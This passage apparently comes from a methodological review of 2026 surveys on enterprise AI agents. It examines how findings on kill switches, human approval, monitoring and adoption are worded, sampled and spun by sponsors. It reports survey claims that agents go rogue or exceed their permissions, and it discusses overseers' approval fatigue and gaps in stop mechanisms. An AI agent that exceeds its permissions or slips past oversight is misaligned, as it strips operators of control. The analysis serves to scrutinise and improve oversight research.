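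The two surveys of security leaders differ most sharply. Only 5% of Okta's respondents could not identify or stop rogue AI at all, while only 5% of Saviynt's felt confident that they could contain a compromised agent. If these figures are read as measures of ability, Okta's suggests that almost all security leaders can stop an agent, and Saviynt's suggests that almost none can.

Okta's and Saviynt's findings can both be true. A security chief who could cut off an agent only after it had copied the customer database would fall outside Okta's 5%, because she can stop it eventually, and outside Saviynt's 5%, because she has little reason to feel confident. Saviynt also covers copilots and other AI applications, and reports that 95% "doubt" they could detect or contain misuse. That figure and the 5% add up to 100%, which suggests that Saviynt counted everyone short of "confident" as a doubter,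 including anyone who was merely unsure.

Okta's figures on speed are also ambiguous. It reports that 26% of organisations can revoke an agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours. If the 55% includes the 26%, then 40% of organisations take longer than that but are not wholly unable to stop an agent. If it does not, only 14% are in that position. Okta also found that half of the organisations in its "advanced" group could revoke access within minutes, and presents this as a benefit of maturity. But respondents had to describe their organisation as having "automated, real-time access controls" for all human and AI identities to join that group, so it is odd that the other half could not revoke an agent's access within minutes.

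### Three versions of "pull the plug"

WRITER has published one result in three forms. In its press release, 35% of executives "aren't very confident" that they could pull the plug on a rogue agent if it started causing financial or reputational damage. In *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 35% "couldn't immediately" do so. WRITER's download page, *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026), claims that 23% of senior executives "can't stop a rogue agent".

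None of the three versions gives the question or the answer options. The press release is probably closest to what respondents saw, since it is the only version that describes the situation in detail, and the words "very confident" suggest a scale from "very confident" to "not at all confident". Even then, it is unclear who the 35% are. If they are everyone who did not choose "very confident", including people who were fairly confident, then the other 65% were very confident and WRITER has made a reassuring result sound worrying. If they are only those who chose "not very confident" or lower, then more than a third of executives had serious doubts.

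The blog version restates a finding about how confident respondents feel as one about what they can't do, and it adds the word "immediately". An executive could be very confident that the IT department could shut an agent down within the hour and still have to admit that she couldn't do it immediately. A single question could not have measured both, unless the original wording contained "immediately" and the press release left it out.

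The 23% is harder to explain. It could be a subset of the 35%, such as executives who chose the lowest option on the scale. It could also be a copying mistake, because the download page gives 23% as the share of companies that see a significant return on their spending on AI agents. That page also differs from the press release in putting the share of chief executives who fear for their jobs at 61% rather than 64%, and in listing Australia among the countries surveyed but not Ireland or Benelux. Yet the blog post and the download page both give 36% for the neighbouring figure, the share of executives without a plan to supervise their agents. WRITER may have used a different selection of the data for the download page, or somebody may have typed the wrong number.

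Other writers have made the wording even stronger. CMOtech UK reports that more than a third of executives were "not confident" they could shut an agent down, omitting the "very". Wondrasek writes that 35% of organisations "cannot shut down" a rogue agent. He notes that the methodology is unverified but treats Kiteworks' 60% as corroboration. The 60% figure is poor corroboration for 35%, particularly since one survey may have measured confidence and the other the ability to act quickly.

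All the respondents in WRITER's departmental breakdown worked in human resources, finance, legal, marketing, sales or a department listed as "CS". An executive in one of these departments would normally ask IT to stop an agent, so her confidence may reflect how much she trusts IT. That is useful to know, but it doesn't tell us how many agents nobody can stop.

### Having a switch and testing it

American Banker's headline said that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting. The figure comes from a survey by Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, which asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Kill-switch protocols were the choice of 34%, and reporting AI failures to regulators was the choice of 38%. American Banker added the two.

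A "least prepared" question ranks a bank's weaknesses against one another. A bank with an excellent kill switch would still name it if its other controls were even better, and a bank with no kill switch might name regulatory reporting because that worries it more. The true share of banks without a kill switch could therefore be far below 34% or far above 72%. The survey shows that many bankers consider these two areas weak compared with their other preparations.

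Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, told the same publication that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control". Surveys get lower numbers when they ask about testing than when they ask about confidence. In Keepit's poll, 94% of respondents were confident that their disaster recovery plans covered agents, but only 32% tested those plans monthly, according to Campus Technology. Monthly testing is a demanding standard, though, and a company that holds a serious exercise every quarter would not meet it.

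Economist Enterprise found that 30% of organisations had robust, fully tested ways to roll back an agent's actions, and that 43% had recovery processes that did not cover all agents or all types of incident. Rolling back an agent's actions is a different task from stopping the agent. The retailer's manager can stop new refunds with a button, but to undo those already paid, she has to recover the money from several hundred customers, some of whom will have spent it. A company could be good at one task and bad at the other, so these figures are not a substitute for ISACA's 12%.

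### What counts as a human in the loop

Questions about human approval have the same weakness as questions about stopping. The retailer's rule that a supervisor must approve every refund above £200 works only if she has the authority to refuse and the agent waits for her answer. If the agent can split a £300 refund into two payments of £150, neither will reach her. If the agent can send a refused request to a colleague, her refusal changes very little. Nobody knows whether she would spot a bad request unless somebody has tested her with one.

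In ISACA's poll, 36% of respondents chose the strictest category, in which people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen. ISACA concludes that much AI activity appears to take place without human oversight. But another 26% said that people review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said that people step in when an alert goes off. Since these are also forms of oversight, 73% reported some oversight, and 20% did not know. The strictest category also doesn't account for how important each action is. A company that approves thousands of trivial actions but lets a few large payments through unchecked would qualify, while one that approves only the large payments would not.

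By contrast, Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) states that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. A supervisor who approves most actions in advance already knows about them, so at most 9% of those organisations could be working the way 36% of ISACA's respondents described. The two surveys reached different people, and some respondents may have taken "what an agent did" to mean the completed result, which nobody can see beforehand. The 91% also covers very different delays, since it would include both a retailer that sees each refund a second after payment and one that finds out from its bank statement.

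A small case study shows how much the form of a question can affect the answer. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) analysed 98 interviews from eleven teams in one software company. In one team, the interviewer asked "Can the agent execute actions?" and let people choose several answers from a list. Of 33 respondents, 32 selected at least one capability, such as editing files, running commands or opening changes for review.

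This near-universal figure may overstate the use of autonomous agents, because the item did not separate what a tool offers from what the respondent used, or record how closely anyone supervised it. A programmer whose software could run commands would tick the box even if she had switched that feature off. A different form in the same company had a single-choice question about execution and human control. Of ten respondents, one said the AI acted without supervision, three said it needed approval, two said it did not act at all, and four were unsure.

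Verì does not combine the two results or calculate a company-wide rate of agent use. The samples are tiny, and the interviewer was an employee who typed in answers during the calls, so neither result is strong evidence about other companies. The contrast is still instructive, because a press release could have reported the first result as "97% of developers have agents that take action" without stating anything false.

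Another question in the study combined knowing an AI policy and following it into one option. Respondents could say that they were unaware of any policy, that they knew of one but were unclear about the details, or "Yes, and follows it". Anyone who knew the policy well but ignored it had no accurate option. Questions about human approval can have the same flaw if the only option for a company with an approval rule implies that staff obey it.

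### Present but unable to judge

Even when a person actually approves each action, the approval may provide little oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that prolonged use of AI can weaken the skills an overseer needs. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people facing constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, adds to the problem.

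Suppose the retailer's supervisor receives 240 refund requests in a two-hour shift. She has 30 seconds for each to look at the photograph, find the order and check the customer's history. After a week in which nearly all the requests were fine, she may look only at the agent's summary. If the agent has mistaken a photograph of an old kettle for one of the new kettle, the summary will repeat the mistake. The retailer could still report a human in the loop on every survey discussed here.

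Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to tell whether an overseer is still judging requests. An employer could watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or for overseers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. The employer could also plant known errors among the requests and count how many the overseer catches. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. It also recommends that overseers not benefit from the outputs they approve. At the retailer, a supervisor whose bonus depends on clearing the queue has a reason to click "approve".

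This position paper draws on decades of research into automation and on early studies of people who work with AI. It does not measure how many companies have ineffective overseers. It also addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, replying that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. That difference is real, but how quickly people will adapt is still an open question. Even if they adapt quickly, a survey answer of "yes" to human approval establishes, at best, that a person was there.

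### The wording of the EU AI Act

European law describes intervention in more detail than any of these surveys do. The human oversight rules in the EU AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 14*, apply to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring. The retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside it. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets their overseers monitor them, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

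The last phrase covers something the published survey wordings leave out. If the refund agent stops after telling a customer that the money is on its way but before making the payment, the system has halted in a poor state. Writing about banks in American Banker, Meghji similarly warns that pulling an AI system offline in the middle of processing payments, with no fallback, is an operational incident in itself. The organisations in Salt's survey that can stop an agent only by taking down the application may well have this problem.

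Article 14 covers noticing a problem and having a mechanism for intervening fairly well. It also addresses judgement by referring to interpretation and automation bias. Authority is covered in Article 26(2) of the Act, which, according to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, makes the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) responsible for giving overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager at the deployer may know whether she has permission to stop a system without knowing what the provider's stop button does.

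Article 14, however, sets no time limit for a stop and does not mention other agents, leftover access rights or drills. "Safe state" arguably covers queued payments, but a company would have to decide that for itself. Most employers also had no legal duty to meet this standard when they answered the 2026 surveys. Wondrasek gave a deadline of 2 August 2026 for documented shutdown procedures, but Forkast reports that the requirements for high-risk workplace AI will not apply until December 2027.

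The most specific rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Apart from some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. An inspector could check the records for two names on every match, but would need something like Mitchell and colleagues' planted errors to find out whether either person had checked the match properly.

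## Who answers, and which organisations do they represent?

Even if a question about stopping an agent were perfectly worded, the results would describe only the people who answered it. Suppose 60% of them say that whoever is on duty can halt every refund within five minutes. Whether that figure holds for retailers in general depends on how the researchers found the respondents and who declined to take part.

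### Random samples, panels and membership lists

To draw a random sample, researchers start from a list of the whole population and choose whom to contact at random. The Census Bureau does this for its business survey, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. The bureau samples 1.2 million firms, splits them into groups of 200,000, and sends each group the questionnaire every 12 weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 firms replied in each two-week round. The sample can include firms that have never used AI as well as firms that run a thousand agents.

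With an opt-in panel, nobody knows what chance a given manager had of joining. Quotas help a little, because a survey firm can get the intended mix of countries by stopping at, for example, 500 Americans and 250 Britons. But it can't set a quota for interest in AI agents without knowing how common that interest is. Many sponsors don't reveal whether they used a panel. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) lists the job titles of its 750 respondents, the size of their employers and the month of the survey, but doesn't explain how the research firm Opinion Matters found them.

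A professional body can instead survey its members. It has a complete list of them and could sample them at random, but the results would represent members rather than organisations. A bank that employs 300 security specialists has up to 300 chances of appearing in such a survey, while a small retailer whose owner looks after the computers has none.

Surveys of individuals over-represent large employers for the same reason. Allen's figures show that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56.2% of employment, so more than half of a random sample of workers would come from these firms. Such a sample suits a study of workers but would badly distort an estimate of what the typical firm does.

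### Why a larger sample does not cure bias

The usual margin of error, at most 3.6 percentage points for 750 answers, covers only random sampling error. It doesn't include the bias that results if people with agents are more willing to answer than people without them.

Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), worked through this problem for crime surveys, in which victims and non-victims may reply at different rates. The same reasoning applies to agents. If a share *A* of firms have agents, and firms with and without agents reply at rates *r*₁ and *r*₀, the survey will find

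estimate = *A* × *r*₁ / (*A* × *r*₁ + (1 − *A*) × *r*₀)

Suppose researchers invite 10,000 retailers to take a survey, and 2,000 of them have a refund agent. If 15% of the retailers with agents reply, compared with 5% of the rest, the researchers will receive 300 replies from retailers with agents and 400 from retailers without. They will report that 43% have agents, when the true figure is 20%. If they invite ten times as many similar retailers, they will receive 7,000 replies and still report 43%.

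The number of replies doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them can't correct the estimate. It only reduces the published margin of error, in this case from 3.7 points to 1.2, which makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley suspected a bias of this sort in a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner. Its estimate of the number of victims was ten times higher than estimates that did not rely on surveys. In surveys about agents, the bias could go either way, since managers may be as eager to talk about successes as to keep quiet about failures.

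### Respondents who invent their answers

Panel members usually have to pass the screening questions to be paid, so some have a reason to claim a job they don't have. Florêncio and Herley point out that a small share of dishonest answers distorts a survey most when what it measures is rare. If 1% of people have experienced a crime and another 1% falsely say they have, half of the reported cases are false.

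Senior technology jobs are rare too. Suppose a panel of 100,000 people includes 200 chief technology officers of large firms. If only 1% of the other members claim to hold that job, 998 impostors will pass the screening along with the 200 real officers, and about five in six respondents will be impostors. Adding another screening question about job titles wouldn't help much, because the impostors would lie again. The research firm would have to check something harder to fake, such as a work email address or a professional profile.

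AI makes the problem of fake respondents worse. A person can have a chatbot write plausible answers as the technology chief of a company that doesn't exist, and an agent with a web browser could complete the questionnaire many times. Such answers would probably be more consistent than a busy executive's, so checks for careless clicking might not catch them.

False answers can make a survey's results look more or less alarming. If 10% of real managers would say yes to a question, but a fifth of all respondents tick yes or no at random, the survey will report 18%. If the true figure were 90%, it would report 82%. Gravitee's method note mentions neither identity checks nor rejected answers. That isn't evidence that its respondents were false, but readers can't estimate how many might have been.

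### How many organisations have agents?

Surveys of AI adoption show how much the choice of respondents can matter. In December 2026, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that 25.0% of American business establishments used AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey. (The article adds that "another 28.2%" expect to use it within six months, which would bring the total to 53%. But the bureau asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in that period, so the 28.2% almost certainly includes most of the current users.)

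Surveys of IT and security staff have found higher adoption figures for agents alone. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,878 IT and security practitioners around the world in research sponsored by the software company OpenText. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 38% said their organisations had adopted agentic AI, 15% fully and 23% partly. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security implies a figure of at least 82%.

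Some industry surveys report lower figures. Gartner (2025) found that 15% of 360 IT application leaders, all at organisations with at least 250 employees, were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents.

| Source | Population | What counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | US firms of all sizes | AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
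| Bonney and colleagues | The same firms, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| U.S. Census Bureau | US firms with 250 or more employees | AI in business operations | December 2025 to May 2026 | 37% |
| Lichtenberg | US establishments | AI in any business function | Reported December 2026 | 25% |
| Ponemon, via Security Management | IT and security practitioners worldwide | Agentic AI, fully or partly adopted | Published in March | 38% |
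| Cloud Security Alliance | IT and security professionals | Any agents, inferred from the discovery of unknown ones | January 2026 | At least 82% |
| Gartner | IT application leaders in three world regions | Fully autonomous agents, including those under consideration | May and June 2025 | 15% |

Part of the gap between the Census Bureau's and Ponemon's figures comes from timing. Ponemon published its results in March, so it is fairer to compare them with the bureau's figure of 18% for that winter than with the 25% from the end of the year.

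Firm size explains much more of the difference. Bonney and colleagues found that the 18% rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, and the U.S. Census Bureau reports 37% for firms with at least 250 employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate reached 50% to 60%. If most of Ponemon's practitioners worked for large employers, as security specialists often do, size and industry could account for the whole difference.

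But the definitions also differ, which should have made Ponemon's figure lower, because the Census figures include companies that use AI but have no agents. In Deloitte's survey, at most 75% of respondents, all at organisations with AI in daily use, reported any use of agents. Applying that proportion to the 37% of large American firms that use AI suggests that roughly 28% of large firms had an agent.

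Selection alone could quite plausibly turn 28% into Ponemon's 38%, since organisations with agents would have to be only about 1.6 times as likely to appear in a survey about AI as organisations without them. To reach the Cloud Security Alliance's 82%, they would have to be nearly 12 times as likely, and enthusiasm for the subject is unlikely to produce a ratio that high. More likely, the Alliance's survey screened out many organisations without agents, or its respondents counted things as agents that Deloitte's respondents did not.

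Gartner's figure is low largely because its definition covers only tools that "do not require human oversight". The retailer's refund agent would not qualify, because a supervisor must approve its larger payments. It would probably qualify under Ponemon's definition, which requires only that an agent can work "without constant oversight".

### A survey with nothing to sell

A survey can produce a high figure even when its sponsor has no product to sell. Allen reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed business executives in November 2025 and estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen attributes a considerable share of the gap between this and the Census Bureau's 18% to the make-up of the samples and the greater use of AI at large firms. Firms with 250 or more employees made up 27.4% of the Atlanta sample but only 2.2% of the Census sample.

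The employment-weighted result from Bonney and colleagues provides a check on that explanation. It covers roughly the same months as the Atlanta figure and also weights each firm by its workforce, but it is only 32%. Weighting by employment therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%, and something else must explain the other 46.

Executives may know about uses of AI that the person who fills in the Census form does not. About 10% to 11% of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. Leaving them out would raise the 18% only to about 20%, but others may have answered "no" without knowing. Allen also suggests that Census respondents may think the question refers to substantial use, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

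Selection can also affect figures that don't come from survey answers. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) used automatically collected records from more than 1,200 organisations, all on the cloud security platform of Woo's employer, Orca. These records may accurately show what those organisations run, but they could not include a business that keeps nothing in the cloud.

### How 306 responses become 22

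A published percentage can be based on far fewer people than answered the survey. Pan and colleagues' survey had 306 respondents, but its main results cover only the 86 with agents in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and some appeared only after particular answers to earlier ones, so the number of answers varied. There were 69 answers about the agent's field of use, 60 about how many steps it takes before a person intervenes, 31 about how the team evaluates it and 22 about how many AI models it uses.

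The paper's abstract mentions the 86 deployed systems and then gives three percentages, which a reader could easily mistake for shares of all 86. It reports that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before human intervention, based on 60 answers, and that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation, based on 31. It also reports that 70% rely on prompting ready-made models. That figure comes from the separate interviews, in which 14 of 20 teams used ready-made models without further training.

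The 74% therefore represents 23 of the 31 people who answered. Even if those 31 had been chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 15 points. Another 55 people with deployed agents didn't answer the question or never saw it. If none of them relied on human evaluation, the share among all 86 would be 27%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but we can't determine it from 31 answers. Teams that don't evaluate their agents at all might be especially likely to skip a question about evaluation.

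Pan and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the answers they had and measuring how much the results vary. This shows how unstable a percentage from 31 answers is, but not how the missing 55 would have answered.

Still, the paper prints the number of answers beside each result, so readers can work all this out, which they can't do for Deloitte's 21%.

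### Shares of respondents, firms and agents

Suppose nine small retailers each run two agents and monitor both, while one large retailer runs 182 agents and monitors none. Then 90% of the retailers monitor their agents, but they monitor only 9% of all the agents (18 of 200). If a survey reaches one manager at each small retailer and 11 at the large one, 45% of respondents (9 of 20) work for a retailer that monitors its agents. A press release could accurately report any of these three percentages.

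Most practitioner surveys count respondents but report the result as a share of organisations. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's headline refers to 82% of enterprises, but the survey questioned 418 individuals. The share of respondents equals the share of organisations surveyed if each person comes from a different organisation and describes it correctly. If several people come from the same organisation, it is counted several times.

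The mix of respondents' jobs can also affect a survey's result. Security Management reports that 65% of the top executives in Ponemon's survey said their organisations had tools or processes for responding to the misuse of AI, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. A sample with four executives for every technician would give 59%, and a sample with four technicians for every executive would give 41%. A vendor that repeated its survey and moved from the second mix to the first could therefore report an 18-point improvement even if no organisation had added tools or processes.

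### When one answer adds billions

Florêncio and Herley's best-known argument is about surveys that ask for a number, such as the amount a victim lost, and use the answers to estimate a national total. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the estimate, whether or not the claim is true.

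One or two answers can greatly change an estimate, even in a carefully run survey. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft and discarded two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Florêncio and Herley report that including both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. In a 1983 survey of household finances, an error in recording one person's answer added $1 trillion to the estimate of American household wealth.

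Mistakes like these don't cancel out, because a victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. Florêncio and Herley compare this with surveys of sexual behaviour, in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners, although the averages should match in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. Excluding the few people who claim very large numbers removes most of the discrepancy.

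Honest answers can cause the same instability when a few people account for most of the total. In one set of American internet-crime complaints, the average loss was $5,580 but the median was $575. A random sample might include one of the few very large losses or miss them all. There can also be very few useful answers. Florêncio and Herley calculate that one survey of 4,000 people included about three phishing victims.

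They recommend discarding any estimate published without its median or some other measure of how concentrated the answers are. The Federal Reserve's survey of household wealth deals with the problem by adding a separate sample of very rich households. A survey of agents could likewise sample the heaviest users separately and check their figures.

The argument applies to averages and totals, and much less to yes-or-no questions. One respondent in 750 can change a percentage by only 0.13 points, however extreme that person's experience. A single exaggerated answer therefore has little effect on the incident rates that vendors publish, though poor selection of respondents and unclear wording can still distort them.

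Shostack, in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, partly defended surveys in response to the paper. He distinguished surveys of what people know, such as their security budget, from surveys of what they think, such as how they intend to vote. He argued that both could be useful, but doubted that many security surveys were. For example, knowing the average number of security staff at an aircraft manufacturer, an insurer and a software company would not help any of them decide how many to employ. Herley replied that he liked the distinction, and that surveys "done right are a great tool".

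Managers asked how many agents their company runs would have to estimate if they had no reliable inventory, a common gap in the EMA survey. At a large company, the estimate could easily be wrong by hundreds.

### Gravitee's three million agents

In February 2026 Gravitee announced that large firms in the US and UK were running three million AI agents. Nobody had counted them. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) explains that the average respondent reported 36.9 agents, and that Gravitee applied this average to 8,250 British and 77,000 American businesses with 250 or more employees:

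36.9 × 85,250 ≈ 3,146,000

With 750 respondents, each agent a respondent reports adds about 114 to the estimated total. If one person answers 5,000 instead of 37, the total rises by about 564,000, or nearly a fifth. That person could be describing a bank that has 5,000 agents, or might have counted every employee's copy of an AI assistant as a separate agent. Neither Gravitee's releases nor CSO Online gives the median, so by Florêncio and Herley's rule the estimate should be discarded.

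Jitterbit (2026), which sells software for connecting business systems, found a roughly similar average: its respondents had 28 agents on average and expected to have 40 by the end of the year. This makes 36.9 more believable as an average for companies that take part in such surveys, but it doesn't show that the other firms in Gravitee's 85,250 have nearly as many.

Those firms may well have fewer agents. Quinn reports in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of ‘Going Rogue’* that 81% of Gravitee's respondents were past the planning stage with agents, whereas the Census Bureau found that 37% of large American firms used any AI at all. If 37% of the 85,250 firms had agents, and each had as many as the firms in Gravitee's sample that were past planning, the total would be about 1.4 million. Census respondents may have overlooked some AI, but the bureau's question also covers far more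 than agents, so the true number could be even lower.

By June Gravitee had a new total. Mitchell (2026), in *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns*, writes that respondents "reported 7,239,650 AI agents". This total is also the result of multiplication rather than a count. The British part, given by Mitchell (2026) in *Gravitee launches Gamma as UK AI agents top 713,130*, is exactly 8,250 × 86.44, and the American remainder is exactly 77,000 × 84.76. At an average of about 85 agents each, the 750 respondents reported about 64,000 agents in total, less than 1% of the published figure.

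Gravitee concluded that the number of agents had more than doubled in six months. That may be true, since companies were adding agents. But the average would also have risen from 36.9 to about 85 if seven or eight of the 750 new respondents had reported 5,000 agents each and everyone else had answered as before. The median from each survey would have shown whether the typical firm had more agents or a few firms had reported very large numbers.

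### Was 47% the monitored or the unmonitored share?

Gravitee's February announcement also led to two opposite versions of one result. Gravitee's release states that 47% of agents are *not* actively monitored or secured, while CSO Online puts the unmonitored share at 53%. Quinn gives both versions in one article. He first writes that nearly half of agents are at risk, and later that organisations monitor or secure an average of only 47%, which leaves more than half without oversight.

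Some of the arithmetic supports Gravitee's release. Of 3.15 million agents, 47% is 1.48 million, close to the 1.5 million in the headlines, while 53% would be 1.67 million. In March, Gravitee also published the share of agents that were unmonitored in each of five industries. The shares ranged from 42% in healthcare to 50% in manufacturing, with a simple average of 47%.

However, all these figures came from Gravitee's press releases, so an early mistake about which share was which could have spread to the rest. CSO Online describes the 53% as the average across respondents and gives details of the calculation that the release omits, which suggests that its reporter saw fuller results. The conflict remains unresolved, so no figure more precise than "about half" is safe to quote.

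Whichever version is right, Gravitee needs a further assumption to estimate the number of unmonitored agents from it. CSO Online and Quinn both describe an average of the percentages that respondents gave, which counts a firm with two agents as heavily as a firm with 5,000. Multiplying that average by the total number of agents works only if firms with many agents monitor the same proportion of them as firms with few. If one of the 750 respondents did have 5,000 agents, that firm would hold 18% of all the agents in the sample. Whether it monitored all of them or none would barely change the average, but in an estimate that counted every agent equally, it would change the number of unmonitored agents by more than half a million.

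## How do sponsors' interests affect the results?

A sponsor can make a survey favour its product without falsifying any answers. Suppose a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents that issue refunds surveys retailers. It can ask how many refunds go unmonitored but not how many go wrong. It can include only retailers that are already shopping for security tools. If the answer options are "very confident", "somewhat confident" and "not confident", it can count the "somewhat confident" retailers as doubters. It also chooses which results to release and writes the headline.

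Publishing only some results can mislead readers even when the data are genuine. If exactly half of the retailers in each of five countries lack monitoring, the countries' survey results will still vary around 50% by chance, and the highest will be about 53% on average. A press release about that country alone would report a real result but exaggerate the problem.

### What different sponsors gain

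A security vendor benefits when a survey finds gaps its product could fill, while a company that sells agents benefits more from reports that businesses are ready for them. A consultancy benefits most when clients are both ambitious and unprepared. Deloitte, for example, surveyed companies at what it called the leading edge of AI and reported that few had mature governance for agents.

These interests don't dictate what a sponsor publishes. WRITER sells agents, yet it publicised executives' doubts about stopping them.

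Two vendors of identity software got opposite survey results, but both concluded that companies need identity products. In a survey that Strata commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. Strata concluded that companies need identity infrastructure built for agents. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 96% of executives were confident that their identity systems could secure non-human identities, a category that includes agents. Okta called executives overconfident and recommended its own identity products. Either company could be right, and Okta had some evidence of overconfidence, since 52% of the office workers it surveyed had used AI tools without approval. But both vendors would probably have recommended identity products whatever their surveys found.

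Part of the gap between 18% and 96% may come from how the vendors counted. Strata's 18% includes only respondents who chose the highest level of confidence. Adding those who were moderately or slightly confident would raise it to 82%.

### Okta's renewal survey

In January 2026 the research firm AlphaSights surveyed 150 IT and security decision-makers for Okta. Okta promotes Cross App Access (XAA), an open protocol that lets companies approve, limit and revoke the connections that agents make between applications. Okta wants software companies to adopt XAA, and it aimed the survey results at them.

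Okta reported that 98% of decision-makers would consider controls for AI agents "to some degree" when renewing software contracts. That total combines 17% who called the controls a significant requirement, 59% who said they would have a strong positive influence and 22% who said they would have a moderate one. A company in either of the last two groups might still renew a contract for software that lacked the controls. Okta prints the 17% beside the 98%, but later says that support for protocols like XAA "is now a requirement for many enterprise customers".

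Okta also describes the same answers in two different ways. It first presents the 17% and 59% as views on agent security controls in general, then adds them and says that 76% see XAA as a critical or strong influence on their purchases. A buyer might insist on a kill switch for the refund agent without having heard of XAA. Unless the question mentioned both XAA and security controls in general, one of Okta's descriptions is wrong, and Okta doesn't publish the question. It also reports no question about rival protocols or what buyers would pay.

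*AI Agents at Work 2026* is based on a different survey, which the research firm Apprize360 ran in March. In that survey, 34% of executives said their organisation *always* applies the same security controls to its digital workforce as to its human one. In its recommendations, Okta says that "nearly two-thirds" of organisations apply weaker controls to agents. But the remaining organisations could include some that usually apply the same controls or sometimes apply stricter ones. Similarly, 58% of executives reported a security issue *or a close call* involving AI, but a section heading says that the risk has already become a real-world security issue for more than half of organisations.

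### The Cloud Security Alliance's commissioned reports

The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit organisation, but vendors paid for its surveys on agents. Strata, Zenity, Token Security and the identity-software company Aembit each funded one and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who then analysed the answers. The Alliance discloses this arrangement each time, but readers of press coverage may not learn of it. Help Net Security's *AI agents behave like users, but don’t follow the same rules* credits the Strata findings to the Alliance and never mentions Strata.

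Survey headlines tend to match what the sponsor sells. Token Security's software discovers agents, and its survey's headline was that 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about. Zenity's software monitors agents and blocks unwanted actions, and its headline was about agents exceeding their permissions. Vendors naturally ask about the problems they work on, so this pattern is evidence of how sponsors choose topics, not of false results.

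Strata sells software that manages identities and access across different systems. The headline on its survey described enterprises as being in a "time-to-trust" phase and gave no figure. But in the first paragraph of the press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass a compliance audit focused on their agents. Strata wrote in its own article that less than half felt "somewhat confident" of passing. If "somewhat confident" was an answer option, the Alliance probably counted the people who chose it as doubters, because only 16% of respondents are outside the 84%. The share who were less than somewhat confident could then be as low as about 35%.

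The release also leaves out some reassuring answers. It reports that only 21% of organisations keep a real-time registry of their agents, but the web page for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that another 32% keep records that are not real-time, so just over half have some kind of list. Strata used the 21% to claim that nearly 80% of organisations deploying autonomous AI cannot tell in real time what it is doing or who is responsible. But a registry only lists agents, and a retailer with an outdated list might still log every refund its agents issue. Some respondents may also have had no agents to list, since 40% had agents in production and 31% were running pilots or tests.

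According to the web page for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 53% of organisations reported that agents "occasionally or sometimes" exceeded their permissions. The press release omits "occasionally or sometimes", and the Alliance and Zenity both call the violations routine. However, the 53% could understate how many organisations had violations, if it excludes respondents who chose a stronger answer such as "often". In an article promoting the report, Zenity (2026) says that the report gives security leaders the data to argue internally for spending on agent security.

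In the Aembit survey, 228 respondents rated how clearly they could distinguish the actions of agents from those of humans, and 68% did not choose "very clearly". The Cloud Security Alliance's headline, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), omits "very", so it counts people who could distinguish them fairly clearly among those who could not. The full report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), also includes a more favourable result, that 69% agreed they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them.

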